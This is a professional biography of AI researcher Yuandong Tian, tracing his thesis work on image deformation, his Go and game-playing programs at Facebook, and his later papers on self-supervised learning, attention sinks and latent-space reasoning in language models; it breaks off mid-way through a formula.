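# Yuandong Tian: A Professional Biography

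## Who is Yuandong Tian, and how did he come to AI research?

Yuandong Tian is an artificial intelligence researcher and a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a company that aims to build AI that improves itself. He was born in Shanghai, trained in computer vision, and spent about a decade at FAIR, Facebook's (later Meta's) fundamental AI research lab, where his last title was Research Scientist Director. Meta laid him off in October 2025. The new company came out of stealth on 13 May 2026, according to Tech Times' *Self-Improving AI Draws $650 Million* (2026). Huxiu's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), a Chinese survey of similar start-ups, still named him as a co-founder that October.

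His doctoral research dealt with bent and rippled images, and with proofs that a program could straighten them. It did not involve neural networks.

Tian (2010) gives the dates of his early academic career in a short biography accompanying a recorded talk, *A Globally Optimal Data-Driven Approach for Image Distortion Estimation*. He received a bachelor's degree in 2005 and a master's in 2008, both from the computer science and engineering department of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. That year he moved to the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where Srinivasa Narasimhan, a computer vision researcher, advised him. He completed his thesis, *Theory and Practice of Globally Optimal Deformation Estimation* (Tian, 2013), in September 2013.

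### The thesis problem

When a printed page lies at the bottom of a pool, ripples bend the light on its way up, so each letter appears slightly shifted from its true place, by a different amount. Given the flat original, which researchers call the template, and a photograph of the rippled page, a program must work out how far every point has moved. Moving cloth and a beating heart in a medical scan pose the same problem.

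In symbols, T is the template and I_p is the distorted image, where p is a list of numbers describing the warp. A function W(x; p) gives the place where point x of the template ends up, so that

I_p(W(x; p)) = T(x).

The program has to find p. The difficulty depends heavily on d, the number of independent ways the picture can move. A picture that can only slide has d = 2, for sideways and vertical movement, and one that can also turn has d = 3. For water and cloth, d is much larger.

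The standard approach treats this as optimisation. The classic Lucas-Kanade method starts from a guess at p, measures the mismatch between the unwarped photograph and the template, and adjusts p to reduce the mismatch until no small adjustment helps. This can easily fail on a photograph of a brick wall. If the guess is off by a whole brick, the bricks line up again and any small move makes the match worse. The method then stops at a local minimum, where p is wrong but matches better than any nearby value.

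Nearest-neighbour search avoids this problem. The program builds a library of warped copies of the template, each stored with its warp, then finds the copy most similar to the photograph and uses that copy's warp as the answer. Because it compares the photograph against the whole library, it can't get stuck searching in one neighbourhood. But the library has to be huge, because estimating d numbers to within an error of ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d samples.

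### Data-driven descent

The 2010 talk presented a paper of the same title, in which Tian and Narasimhan (2010) combined the two approaches. They later called the method data-driven descent. It goes like this:

1. Warp the template on a computer in many known ways. Because the program chose each warp, every training sample comes with the right answer attached.
2. Find the sample that looks most like the photograph.
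3. Apply the reverse of that sample's warp to the photograph. The sample was only a rough match, so some distortion remains, but less than before.
4. Treat the result as a new, milder problem and go back to step 2, adding up the corrections along the way.

Step 3, which Tian and Narasimhan call the "pull-back", makes distant samples useful. If the photograph has shifted by 8 pixels and the best match in the library by 5, a plain search would stop there, with an error of 3 pixels. This program instead undoes the 5-pixel shift and searches for the remaining 3.

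If each round shrinks the error by a fixed fraction, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Each round needs the same number of samples but covers a smaller range of warps, so the samples are dense near zero distortion and sparse further out. In total, the method needs on the order of C^d log(1/ε) samples, where C is a constant that depends on the image. The 2010 abstract said that the number of samples needed for nearest-neighbour search is exponential in the desired accuracy. Tian and Narasimhan (2012) corrected this in the journal version, *Globally Optimal Estimation of Non-rigid Image Distortion*, to exponential in the number of parameters and polynomial in the accuracy. Both papers give logarithmic growth for their own method.

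An example with invented numbers shows the difference. A picture has shifted by up to 8 pixels left or right and up to 8 pixels up or down, and the shift must be estimated to within an eighth of a pixel. Nearest-neighbour search needs a sample every quarter of a pixel, which makes 64 positions along each axis and 64 × 64 = 4,096 samples. If four samples per axis are enough to halve the error, data-driven descent takes 4 × 4 = 16 samples per round and six rounds to reduce the error from 8 pixels to an eighth, or 96 samples in all. Doubling the precision raises the nearest-neighbour count to 16,384, while data-driven descent needs one more round, for a total of 112. With four parameters instead of two, and the original precision, the counts are about 16.8 million and 1,536.

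The example favours the method. When Tian and Narasimhan later calculated worst-case bounds for actual photographs, about five samples per dimension guaranteed a cut of only 5 per cent per round, even for easy pictures. The theorem removes the penalty for precision, but complex warps still need very many samples because the number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At four samples per dimension, a warp with 20 parameters would need 4^20 samples in each round, or roughly a trillion.

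It also rests on an assumption about the image: similar pictures must have similar warps, and the other way round. Formally, if Δp is the difference between two warps and ΔI the difference between the resulting images, there must be constants L1 and L2 with

L1 ΔI ≤ Δp ≤ L2 ΔI.

The ratio L2/L1 measures how hard it is to tell which warp produced an image. A single object on a plain background has a low ratio. Repeating patterns raise it, because two very different warps can produce nearly the same image.

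### The hierarchical version and the Marr Prize

In *Hierarchical Data-driven Descent for Efficient Optimal Deformation Estimation* (2013), Tian and his adviser, Narasimhan, pointed out two cases where this assumption fails. A little camera noise changes the image without changing the warp, which drives L1 to zero, and a perfectly repeating pattern sends L2 to infinity. In either case, the earlier bound on the number of samples becomes infinite and no longer guarantees anything.

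They weakened the condition so that it compares warps and images only down to a certain scale, and applies to square patches of the picture instead of the whole. For a patch of scale r, the new condition involves two numbers, α and γ. With 1/α samples per dimension, a nearest-neighbour match is guaranteed to reduce the error from r to at most γr. An efficient algorithm can estimate both numbers for a given picture, so a user can tell in advance whether it is easy or hard. Easy pictures needed three to six samples per dimension, compared with 16 to 28 under the older bound, and hard ones needed 12 to 16, compared with 24 to 45.

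The patches form a hierarchy. Large patches can handle big movements but locate them only roughly, while small patches are precise but fail if the movement is too big. The program therefore starts with the whole image, removes most of the distortion, and passes what is left to smaller patches, layer by layer. Only a few things can vary within a small patch, so the lower layers need very few samples. The total number of samples falls to the order of C1^d + C2 log(1/ε), with C1 much smaller than the old C. The exponential term is now added to the logarithmic term instead of being multiplied by it.

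The proof had to account for a slight difference between the two images the program compares, a photograph with part of its warp removed and a template with a small warp applied. Tian and Narasimhan showed that this difference disappears as the patches shrink and that the method still converges on the right answer.

On simulated images with 20-parameter warps, the new version needed 400 samples to reach an accuracy that took the old one 10,000 or more. The paper also has two tests against older methods, one on 200 artificially distorted pictures of repeating patterns and one on 30 frames of real video, each with 232 hand-labelled points. Free-form registration, in the table below, is another optimisation method.

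| Method | Error on repeating patterns (pixels) | Seconds per frame on those patterns | Error on real video (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas-Kanade | 14.79 | 11 | 5.20 |
| Free-form registration | 7.29 | 35 | 3.93 |
| Data-driven descent (2012) | 6.44 | 77 | 2.51 |
| Hierarchical version (2013) | 5.63 | 0.10 | 3.29 |

The newer method is 770 times faster, but its gain in accuracy is less clear, since the older method was still more accurate on real video. On the repeating patterns, switching off the top two layers of the hierarchy lowered the error slightly, from 5.63 to 5.14, probably because those pictures contained little large-scale movement. Switching off six layers raised the error to 8.74, so the lower layers were needed for accuracy.

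The theory also requires far more data than the experiments needed. For pictures that can only slide and turn, the theorem requires about 85,000 samples in easy cases and 2.8 million in hard ones, yet 350 were enough for good results in the simulations. The repeating patterns took some 50 parameters to describe, and Tian and Narasimhan concede that nobody could collect enough samples to meet the conditions of the proof there, though the method still worked. The guarantee therefore does not explain very well why the method works in practice.

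The paper won an Honorable Mention for the Marr Prize, the best-paper award of the International Conference on Computer Vision, in 2013.

### From Google to Facebook

By then the field was changing. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had won ImageNet, the main contest in image recognition, by a wide margin. Until then, vision researchers had mostly designed by hand the features a program should look for, then trained a classifier on them. In deep learning, a neural network with many layers learns the features itself. *Ready, Set, Go! Meet Yuandong Tian*, a 2017 profile by the AI news site Synced, describes him watching AlexNet's success and wondering whether to change his approach. "It was courageous for researchers to shift from traditional approaches to deep learning," he told Synced.

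His prize-winning paper already shows a trace of this. In its review of earlier work, Tian and Narasimhan cite AlexNet as a recent success for layered structures in vision, and add that, as far as they know, none of the earlier hierarchies came with a theoretical guarantee. In 2013 the remark mainly served to set their own method apart, though in hindsight it fits with the years Tian later spent on the theory of neural networks.

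On his homepage, Tian lists a period on Google's self-driving car team in 2013-2014, directly after his doctorate, without describing his work there. According to Synced, he left because he had decided to start afresh by studying deep learning, and Facebook's AI laboratory suited that better. This is the reporter's summary, not a quotation, but the profile draws on an interview with Tian, and nothing in his later career contradicts it.

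The laboratory, then called Facebook AI Research (FAIR), was young. Its founder, Yann LeCun, had invented the convolutional network, the type of neural network behind AlexNet. He became Facebook's director of AI research in late 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *Yann LeCun*, and led the laboratory until January 2018, when Jérôme Pesenti took over, as SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook* (2018) reported. FAIR did research, while a separate group, Applied Machine Learning, put AI into Facebook's products. FAIR kept operating after the company changed its name to Meta, and in July 2025 Fortune (2025) still described it as an internal research group, with LeCun as its chief scientist. Tian never headed it. "Research Scientist Director" is a senior research rank, and Tech Times is wrong to credit him with more than a decade in that position, because it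 was only the last title he held there.

It is unclear exactly when Tian joined Facebook. His homepage lists his time at Google as ending in 2014 but gives no start date for Facebook, and according to Synced he joined in 2015. Both can be right if he changed jobs at the turn of the year or had a gap between them. He may also have arrived late in 2014, if the Synced profile dates him from his first project. Neither source gives a month for the move, but according to Synced he was at Facebook by May 2015, when he asked his intern, Yan Zhu, whether he would like to help write a program that plays Go.

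## What did he build at Facebook between 2015 and 2019?

Tian's first project at Facebook was DarkForest, a program that played Go. It had nothing to do with computer vision, and he had hardly played Go. Three more game projects followed: an agent that won a contest in the shooter Doom, a platform for game research called ELF, and ELF OpenGo, a free Go program that beat top professionals.

### DarkForest

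In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Amateur ranks rise through the kyu grades, then from 1 dan to 7 dan. In 2015 the best programs were no better than 6 dan, according to Synced.

Yan Zhu, the intern, was a doctoral student at Rutgers University and an amateur player. Zhu thought a beginner would struggle to judge the problem, while Tian thought data would matter more than skill at the game.

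Their program, described in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015), treats the board as an image. A 12-layer convolutional network takes in a stack of grids, each holding one kind of fact, such as where the opponent's stones are or which groups are close to capture. It outputs a score for every point on the board. Tian and Zhu trained it on positions from human games, adjusting it until the moves the humans played got high scores. They used two collections, one of about 145,000 games from the online server KGS and one of about 75,000 mostly professional games. Training took around two weeks on four graphics processors (GPUs).

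Their main new idea was to train the network to predict the next three moves instead of one, which gives it more feedback from each position. It correctly predicted the next human move 57.1 per cent of the time, against 55.2 per cent for the best earlier network. The difference in play was much larger. Against Pachi, an open-source program running 100,000 simulations per move, the earlier network won 11 per cent of its games and the best version of DarkForest won 72.6 per cent. One or two critical moves can decide a Go game, so average accuracy is a poor guide to strength.

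DarkForest began playing on KGS on 31 August 2015. Its third version, which still chose moves without looking ahead, held a stable rank of 3 dan.

The network had two notable weaknesses, ladders and kos. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome often depends on a single stone far away. Beginners learn ladders early, but they are rare in recorded games and the network didn't learn them. Tian and Zhu added a small separate search to handle them. A ko is a position where the players could recapture the same stone endlessly, so the rules make a player move elsewhere before recapturing. The network scored ko captures highly even when they were useless. Tian (2016) explained in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* that while the network took one stone, the opponent could often rescue a large group. The network had no estimate of what a move was worth. Tian compared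 its play to the moves a strong player makes without thinking.

Monte Carlo tree search supplied the missing calculation:

1. Start from the current position and follow promising moves until reaching a position the search has not seen.
2. Run the network there to get candidate moves.
3. Play the game out quickly from that point with simple rules, and note who wins.
4. Add the result to the statistics of every position along the path, then start again.

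Each pass is called a rollout. With 1,000 rollouts per move, the first version of DarkForest beat its own network playing alone in 84.8 per cent of games when it searched up to 20 candidates per position, and in 91.6 per cent with only three. A narrower search can look further ahead. But with only three candidates, the program skipped any vital move that the network had ranked fourth or lower, so it stayed weak in close fights.

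The full system, darkfmcts3, used 44 GPUs and 75,000 rollouts per move and reached 5 dan on KGS. A larger version came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016. Tian and Zhu blamed a time-management bug for its loss to the Japanese program Zen, in a game it had been winning. The table of the *Hundred and nineteenth KGS Computer Go Tournament* lists its only other defeat as a loss on time too. In March it came second, again behind Zen, at the UEC Cup in Tokyo, the leading computer Go competition. It then lost an exhibition game to the professional Koichi Kobayashi despite a three-stone head start. In the Go forum thread *Darkforest and Zen 3 stones vs Kobayashi Koichi 9p*, Uberdude (2016) took the loss as a sign of how far the program trailed AlphaGo.

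### Overtaken by AlphaGo

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo. In January 2016 it announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

DarkForest and AlphaGo both combined a move-proposing network with Monte Carlo tree search. Tian thought his network was about as good as the one AlphaGo's team had improved through self-play. The programs differed more in how they judged who was ahead. AlphaGo used a second network, the value network, trained on 30 million games it had played against itself, along with a very fast set of rules for playing games out. DarkForest had no value network and borrowed its playout rules from Pachi. Tian later tried to build fast rules like AlphaGo's. His matched human moves about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for AlphaGo's, but his whole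 system still fell short of AlphaGo.

AlphaGo's search was also more flexible. Given enough rollouts, it could reach moves that its network rated unlikely, whereas DarkForest searched only its network's top three or five. Lee's only win came after a surprising 78th move, which DarkForest would not have searched because its network ranked it 31st.

DeepMind had put far more people and time into AlphaGo than Facebook had put into DarkForest. The AlphaGo paper had twenty authors, at least four or five of whom had years of experience in computer Go, and the team had worked for 18 months. Tian described DarkForest as one researcher's exploratory project that took eight or nine months, only three or four of them intensive. Zhu's internship had ended in August 2015, though engineers helped Tian spread the search over many machines.

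During the Lee match, Tian wrote posts in Chinese on the question-and-answer site Zhihu explaining how AlphaGo worked. The posts went viral, and his blog there gained more than ten thousand followers. He also writes fiction, including a 300,000-word science-fiction novel about four young people travelling on an artificial planet.

At the end of his 2016 analysis, Tian wrote that he expected DeepMind's plan to train a Go program from scratch, without human games, to be extremely hard. DeepMind succeeded in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero. In Synced's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), Tian said he was "very surprised" that about five million games of self-play had been enough.

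### Doom and the ELF platform

By then Tian was working on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its own actions rather than from human examples. In 2016 he and Yuxin Wu, an intern from Carnegie Mellon, entered an agent called F1 in the Visual Doom AI Competition. Bots in shooting games usually cheat by reading the map and the players' positions from the game's memory. In this competition they had to play from the screen image alone, according to the organisers' paper, *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018).

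F1 used an actor-critic method. One output of the network chooses actions, and another estimates how well the game is going, which shows whether an action turned out better than expected. Wu and Tian combined this with a curriculum of tasks that became harder as training went on. They report in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning* (2017) that F1 won 10 of its 11 games and took first place in Track 1, held on a known map, with a score 35 per cent above the runner-up's. However, Wydmuch and colleagues concluded after the 2016 and 2017 contests that bots could not yet compete with people at Doom.

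Agents like this need a huge number of games to learn from, so a slow game slows down the research. *ELF* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2017) presented a faster platform, which Tian built with Qucheng Gong, Wenling Shang, Wu and Larry Zitnick. The name stands for "extensive, lightweight and flexible". ELF runs many games at once in C++, a fast programming language. When enough games are waiting for a decision, it sends them to the neural network as one batch and passes the chosen actions back. Researchers write the learning part in Python, which is slower but easier to change.

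The platform came with Mini-RTS, a small strategy game modelled on StarCraft, in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the area around their units. It ran at 40,000 frames per second on one laptop core. A bot could learn the full game in a day on six processors and one GPU, and the best bots beat the built-in scripted opponents more than 70 per cent of the time. But those opponents were not strong. A human tester beat one in 90 per cent of games and the other in half. The bots chose among only nine general commands, such as building a barracks, and ordinary code carried out the details. ELF's main contribution was speed, which the next Go project depended on.

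### Why copy AlphaZero?

DeepMind followed AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero, a simpler and faster version that also learned chess and shogi, but released neither the code nor the trained networks. In his slides *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian wrote, "Impressive Results, No code, No model". He wanted to know which parts of the method mattered, whether it worked reliably, and how it dealt with ladders. Few laboratories could find out for themselves. Tian estimated that a single GPU would need 15.5 years to generate the 4.9 million games behind the first version of AlphaGo Zero.

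Work on an open copy began in early 2018. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the result, which ran on an extended version of ELF and reused DarkForest's code for the rules of Go. Gong and Zitnick were again co-authors.

The program learns by playing itself:

1. A network with random settings looks at a position and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, its forecast of the result.
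2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 rollouts guided by p and v. The share of visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π. Because the search looks ahead, π is usually better than p.
3. When the game ends, the program stores the positions, the values of π and the actual result, z.
4. Training adjusts the network's settings, θ, to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.
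5. The improved network plays the next games.

Step 4 minimises

J(θ) = (v − z)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the settings small, with c controlling its weight. Training uses no human games. The forecast v also replaces the quick playouts that DarkForest needed.

AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won at least 55 per cent of 400 test games against the current one. AlphaZero dropped this test, removing the wait for its results. Tian and colleagues trained a small network each way for 12 hours, and the AlphaZero version beat the other 100–0.

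The main training run used 2,000 GPUs for self-play and eight for training, whereas DeepMind had used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips for self-play and 64 for training. The run lasted about 16 days and produced about 20 million games. Tian and his colleagues estimated that the model became superhuman after nine days.

### The matches

An earlier prototype, trained in April 2018, played the professionals Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. It won all five games against each of them, for a total of 20–0. Tian and Zitnick (2018) had reported a score of 14–0 in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* when they released the program on 2 May.

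The conditions favoured the humans. The program ran on one GPU, spent 50 seconds (about 80,000 rollouts) on each move, and did not calculate during its opponent's turn. The players had unlimited time, and Facebook paid them, with a large bonus for winning. Most games took three to four hours.

Nobody can rebuild that prototype, because the team changed the code while training it. The later, reproducible model did not play these four professionals, but by the end of training it won about 60 per cent of its games against the prototype, so it is safe to infer that its strength was superhuman.

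The team also tested the prototype against Leela Zero, then the strongest open-source Go program. Tian and Zitnick first announced a score of 200–0. Leela Zero's developers pointed out a problem, and their program turned out to have been running with less time than intended. The rerun, with 50 seconds per move for both sides, ended 198–2. The 2019 paper reports a score of 980–18 from a longer series.

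### What the training run showed

The network's results against fixed opponents swung up and down throughout training, even when the team reduced the size of each adjustment. The usual measure did not show these swings because it compared each version only with the one just before it. Its score kept rising even when the program got worse against older versions.

The rate at which the network chose the same move as professional players levelled off at about 46 per cent after less than a tenth of the training. The network kept getting stronger, so its later gains did not come from playing more like a human.

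The network still played ladders badly. When the team tested it on 100 of them, it learned them slowly, got worse each time the training adjustments became smaller, and never fully mastered them. Quadrupling the rollouts reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. DarkForest had the same weakness, seemingly because ladders were rare in human games, but this program generated its own games. Tian and colleagues suspected that the convolutional network was memorising particular ladders instead of learning the general rule. Ladders are also hard to search because only one long sequence is correct. A program with a 95 per cent chance of finding each move in a 30-move ladder would find the whole sequence only about 21 per cent of the time. According to Tian's slides, the team's program still won by choosing moves that avoided ladders.

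The team had expected the program to learn the endgame first and work backwards, since the only reward comes at the end. Facebook (2019) said publicly that it did, which is the opposite of how humans learn. The paper's account is more cautious. The opening lagged a little, but the middle game and endgame improved at almost the same rate, and Tian and colleagues could not fully explain why.

The finished network still played better when it searched further ahead. With twice as many rollouts as its opponent, it won 80 to 90 per cent of games as White and 55 to 75 per cent as Black, though the advantage as Black almost disappeared at high rollout counts.

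### What people used it for

Facebook released the code, the trained models and the 20 million self-play games, but acknowledged that most researchers lacked the computing power to repeat the training. Go players soon found uses for the program. In another forum thread, *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, Uberdude reported that someone had converted the network to Leela Zero's format. Leela Zero later trained partly on data from ELF OpenGo's networks. An official of the Korea Baduk Association, the country's Go body, told Facebook that almost every competitive professional in Korea was using ELF OpenGo to analyse games. Facebook also published its analysis of 87,000 professional games played since 1700.

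Researchers used ELF OpenGo as a benchmark, but it was soon surpassed. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, a program that learned about 50 times more efficiently, by its developer's estimate, and won 246 of 400 games in one match against ELF OpenGo. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still lists ELF and OpenGo among self-play software.

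## What did he contribute to the theory and practice of neural networks, and with whom?

While Tian was building game programs, he also tried to explain why training a neural network works. The standard method, gradient descent, changes the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In practice it usually finds good solutions, even though it should get stuck in local minima because it uses only local information, as does the Lucas-Kanade method in his thesis work.

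Tian (2017) was the sole author of *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, which studied a toy problem in which one small network learns to copy another of the same shape. He proved that with a single unit and a small enough random start, gradient descent finds the right weights with a probability close to one half or higher. In *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) studied a harder case, with two layers of unknown weights. They proved that a bad local minimum exists and that gradient descent sometimes reaches it, but that repeated random restarts will find the right answer. Simon Du of Carnegie Mellon led that paper, and Tian was third of five authors.

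### Learning from images without labels

Tian's best-known theoretical paper is about self-supervised learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images. The program makes two altered views of a photograph, for example by cropping one and blurring the other, and trains the network to give matching outputs for both. A network that gives the same output for every image also meets this goal but is useless, a failure researchers call collapse.

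Contrastive methods prevent collapse by also pushing apart the outputs for different photographs, which requires many images at once. In 2020 two new methods, BYOL and SimSiam, left out this second step and still did not collapse. Tian, Xinlei Chen and Surya Ganguli set out to explain why in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (2021). Tian was first author. Chen, a colleague at FAIR, had co-developed SimSiam, and Ganguli worked at both Stanford and FAIR.

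Both methods send the two views down separate branches. The online branch is the network plus a small extra network called the predictor. The target branch is a copy of the network, or a slowly moving average of its past versions. Training makes the online branch match the target, and a rule called stop-gradient prevents it from adjusting the target in return. In symbols, training minimises

J = ½ E‖W_p f₁ − StopGrad(f₂)‖²,

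where f₁ and f₂ are the two branches' outputs for the two views, W_p is the predictor and E is the average over the data.

Tian and colleagues analysed the simplest version, in which every part is linear and just multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If W is the network's matrix and there is no predictor, training changes it at the rate

dW/dt = −WX′ − ηW.

X′ measures how much views of the same image differ. The number η is the weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly throughout training. Both terms push W towards zero, where every image gives the same output. Keeping the predictor but removing the stop-gradient also pushes W towards zero, under a technical condition.

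With both in place, a feature of the image can grow. Suppose s is the strength of one feature in the network's output, p is the predictor's strength for that feature, and σ² is the amount by which the views differ. When the target is an exact copy of the network,

ds/dt = 2ps[1 − (1 + σ²)p] − 2ηs.

While p is below 1/(1 + σ²), the prediction falls short of the target and the first term is positive, so training can strengthen the feature. Without the stop-gradient, training would also close the gap by shrinking the target.

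Collapse is still possible. With σ² = 0.25 and η = 0.1, if weight decay has already brought the network and predictor into balance, a feature whose p is below about 0.12 fades to nothing, while one above that settles at about 0.68. If η is more than 0.2, every feature fades. The predictor and the stop-gradient therefore make it possible to avoid collapse, but whether the network avoids it depends on the settings and the starting values.

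Because the proofs assume linear networks and unusually regular data, the theory needed testing on real networks, which are not linear. One prediction was that predictors with a symmetric matrix would fail when the target is an exact copy of the network, but would work if weight decay applied to the predictor alone. On STL-10, a small image collection, a real network with such a predictor scored 36.6 per cent in the first case and 71.1 per cent in the second.

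DirectPred was a bolder test. According to the theory, a trained predictor ends up aligned with the statistics of its own input, with p proportional to the square root of s. If so, there should be no need to train it:

1. Keep a running average of how the network's outputs correlate with each other.
2. Split this correlation matrix into independent directions, each with a strength s.
3. Set the predictor's strength in each direction to √s, plus a small boost to help weak features grow.

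The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images that a simple classifier labelled correctly using the network's features. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Predictor | 60 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained | 59.4 | 69.9 |
| Linear, set by DirectPred | 64.4 | 72.4 |
| Two-layer, trained (BYOL's default) | 64.7 | 72.5 |

DirectPred clearly beat a trained predictor of the same kind and almost equalled a more complex one. But not every calculated predictor works well. When Tian and colleagues repeatedly replaced the predictor with the one that had the smallest error, accuracy on STL-10 was at most about 41 per cent, compared with 74 to 75 per cent for a trained predictor. Their explanation is that the network has to grow along with the predictor, and can't if the predictor gets too far ahead.

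*Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision* (2021), a follow-up by Xiang Wang, Xinlei Chen, Du and Tian, introduced DirectCopy, which drops the square-root rule and uses the correlation matrix as the predictor. It needs less computation than DirectPred and did substantially better. It still relies on the alignment between the predictor and its input, so that part of the theory looks sounder than the square-root rule.

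### Attention sinks

By 2023 Tian was also working on large language models, which generate text one token at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention gives every earlier token a weight, and the model combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. To avoid repeating work, the model stores two vectors for each token in a cache. The cache keeps growing during a long conversation, and the model also gets worse once the conversation is longer than the texts it was trained on, which for Llama 2 were up to about 4,000 tokens.

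Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that the obvious remedy, keeping only the most recent tokens, breaks the model as soon as the first tokens drop out. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On a book of 65,000 tokens, a Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020.

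The cause is the formula for the attention weights, called softmax. If token i has score x_i, its weight is

e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j).

The attention weights always add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. In training, models learn to put the surplus weight on the first tokens, because those are visible from every later position. Xiao and colleagues called these tokens attention sinks. Suppose the first token takes 80 per cent of the weight and the others share 20. If it is deleted, softmax scales the others up to 100 per cent, five times their usual weight, and the model's later calculations go wrong.

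The meaning of the first four tokens hardly matters. When the researchers replaced them with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens.

Their fix, StreamingLLM, always keeps the first four tokens along with the recent ones, and numbers positions by their place in the cache instead of in the text. It needs no retraining. Models from four families (Llama 2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia) stayed stable over 4 million tokens. Keeping four tokens is a practical choice. For the smallest Llama 2 model, perplexity was 11.88 with one initial token, 9.59 with four and 9.54 with eight. The damage from dropping the first tokens also varied a lot, and for one Falcon model perplexity only rose from 12.12 to 17.90.

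StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times faster per token than the only earlier method of acceptable quality, which recalculates the whole recent window for every new token. Simply dropping old tokens is also fast, but the output is useless. On a continuous stream of easy science questions, the largest Llama 2 model scored 0.1 per cent with simple dropping and 91.4 per cent with StreamingLLM, compared with 91.3 per cent when it answered the questions one at a time.

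StreamingLLM does not give the model a longer memory, because the model can't use text that has left the window. Every question in the team's streaming test was about information from 20 lines earlier. The method suits a chatbot that has to run all day, but it won't help a model recall the start of a long book.

Guangxuan Xiao of MIT was first author and did part of the work as an intern at Meta. Tian was second of five authors, and his frequent collaborator Beidi Chen of Carnegie Mellon was another. According to Xiao and colleagues, NVIDIA, Intel and Hugging Face have adopted the method in their software for running language models.

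### Reasoning without words

Language models often do better on hard problems if they first write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tried letting a model reason without writing. They called their method Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Shibo Hao, of the University of California, San Diego, did the work at Meta. Tian is listed last of the seven authors, the place machine-learning papers usually give to the senior adviser.

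Before choosing each token, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Normally it uses the hidden state to pick one token, and that token's vector becomes the next input, so the other information in the hidden state is missing from that input. Coconut instead uses the hidden state itself as the next input, without picking a token. One special marker starts this mode and another ends it, after which the model writes normally.

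Training starts with full written solutions. Each later stage replaces one more written step, beginning with the first, with one or two continuous thoughts. Only the remaining text counts towards the error, so the thoughts need only help predict what comes next, not reproduce the deleted words.

The team built ProsQA, a logic test that uses statements about made-up categories. In one problem, Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. Each category leads to others, and the model has to find the chain that reaches the right answer. When the researchers made the model continue in words after one continuous thought, it gave lempus the highest probability, 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to rorpus, which follows from grimpus. A model writing out its steps would probably have committed to lempus at the start. Hao and his colleagues interpret this as a breadth-first search, which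 follows several branches at the same time.

The results, using the small and old model GPT-2, are mixed. GSM8k is a set of school maths problems.

| Method | GSM8k, % correct | Tokens used | ProsQA, % correct | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 25.0 | 77.5 | 49.4 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 2.2 | 76.7 | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 8.2 | 97.0 | 14.2 |
| Coconut's training stages, no thoughts | 21.6 | 2.3 | 95.5 | 8.2 |
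| Coconut's training stages, blank pauses | 24.1 | 2.2 | 96.6 | 8.2 |

Most of Coconut's gain on ProsQA came from its training schedule, since models that went through the same training stages without any continuous thoughts did almost as well (last two rows). On the maths problems, Coconut scored 10 points higher with continuous thoughts than with blank pauses. Written reasoning scored almost 9 points higher still, but used three times as many tokens. Coconut is also awkward to train, because the model has to compute each thought before it can start on the next.

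*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) is the theoretical sequel. Hanlin Zhu of the University of California, Berkeley, and Hao were joint first authors, and Tian was again last author. Their co-authors included two Berkeley professors, Jiantao Jiao and Stuart Russell. They studied the simple search problem of finding which of two destinations can be reached from a starting point on a map of one-way links.

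Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G, the start is A, and the candidates are E and G. Each point has its own vector, at right angles to all the others. The search then runs as follows:

1. The first input is the vector for A.
2. After one thought, the hidden state is an equal blend of A, B and C.
3. After two thoughts, it is an equal blend of A, B, C, D and E.
4. The model compares this blend with the two candidates. E makes up part of it, with a weight of 1/√5 or about 0.45, and G has a weight of zero. The answer is E.

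In a written chain of thought, either B or C has to come first. If B comes first, the chain reaches a dead end at D and has to go back.

In general, if V_c is the set of points within c steps of the start and u_v is the vector for point v, the thought after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over all v in V_c.

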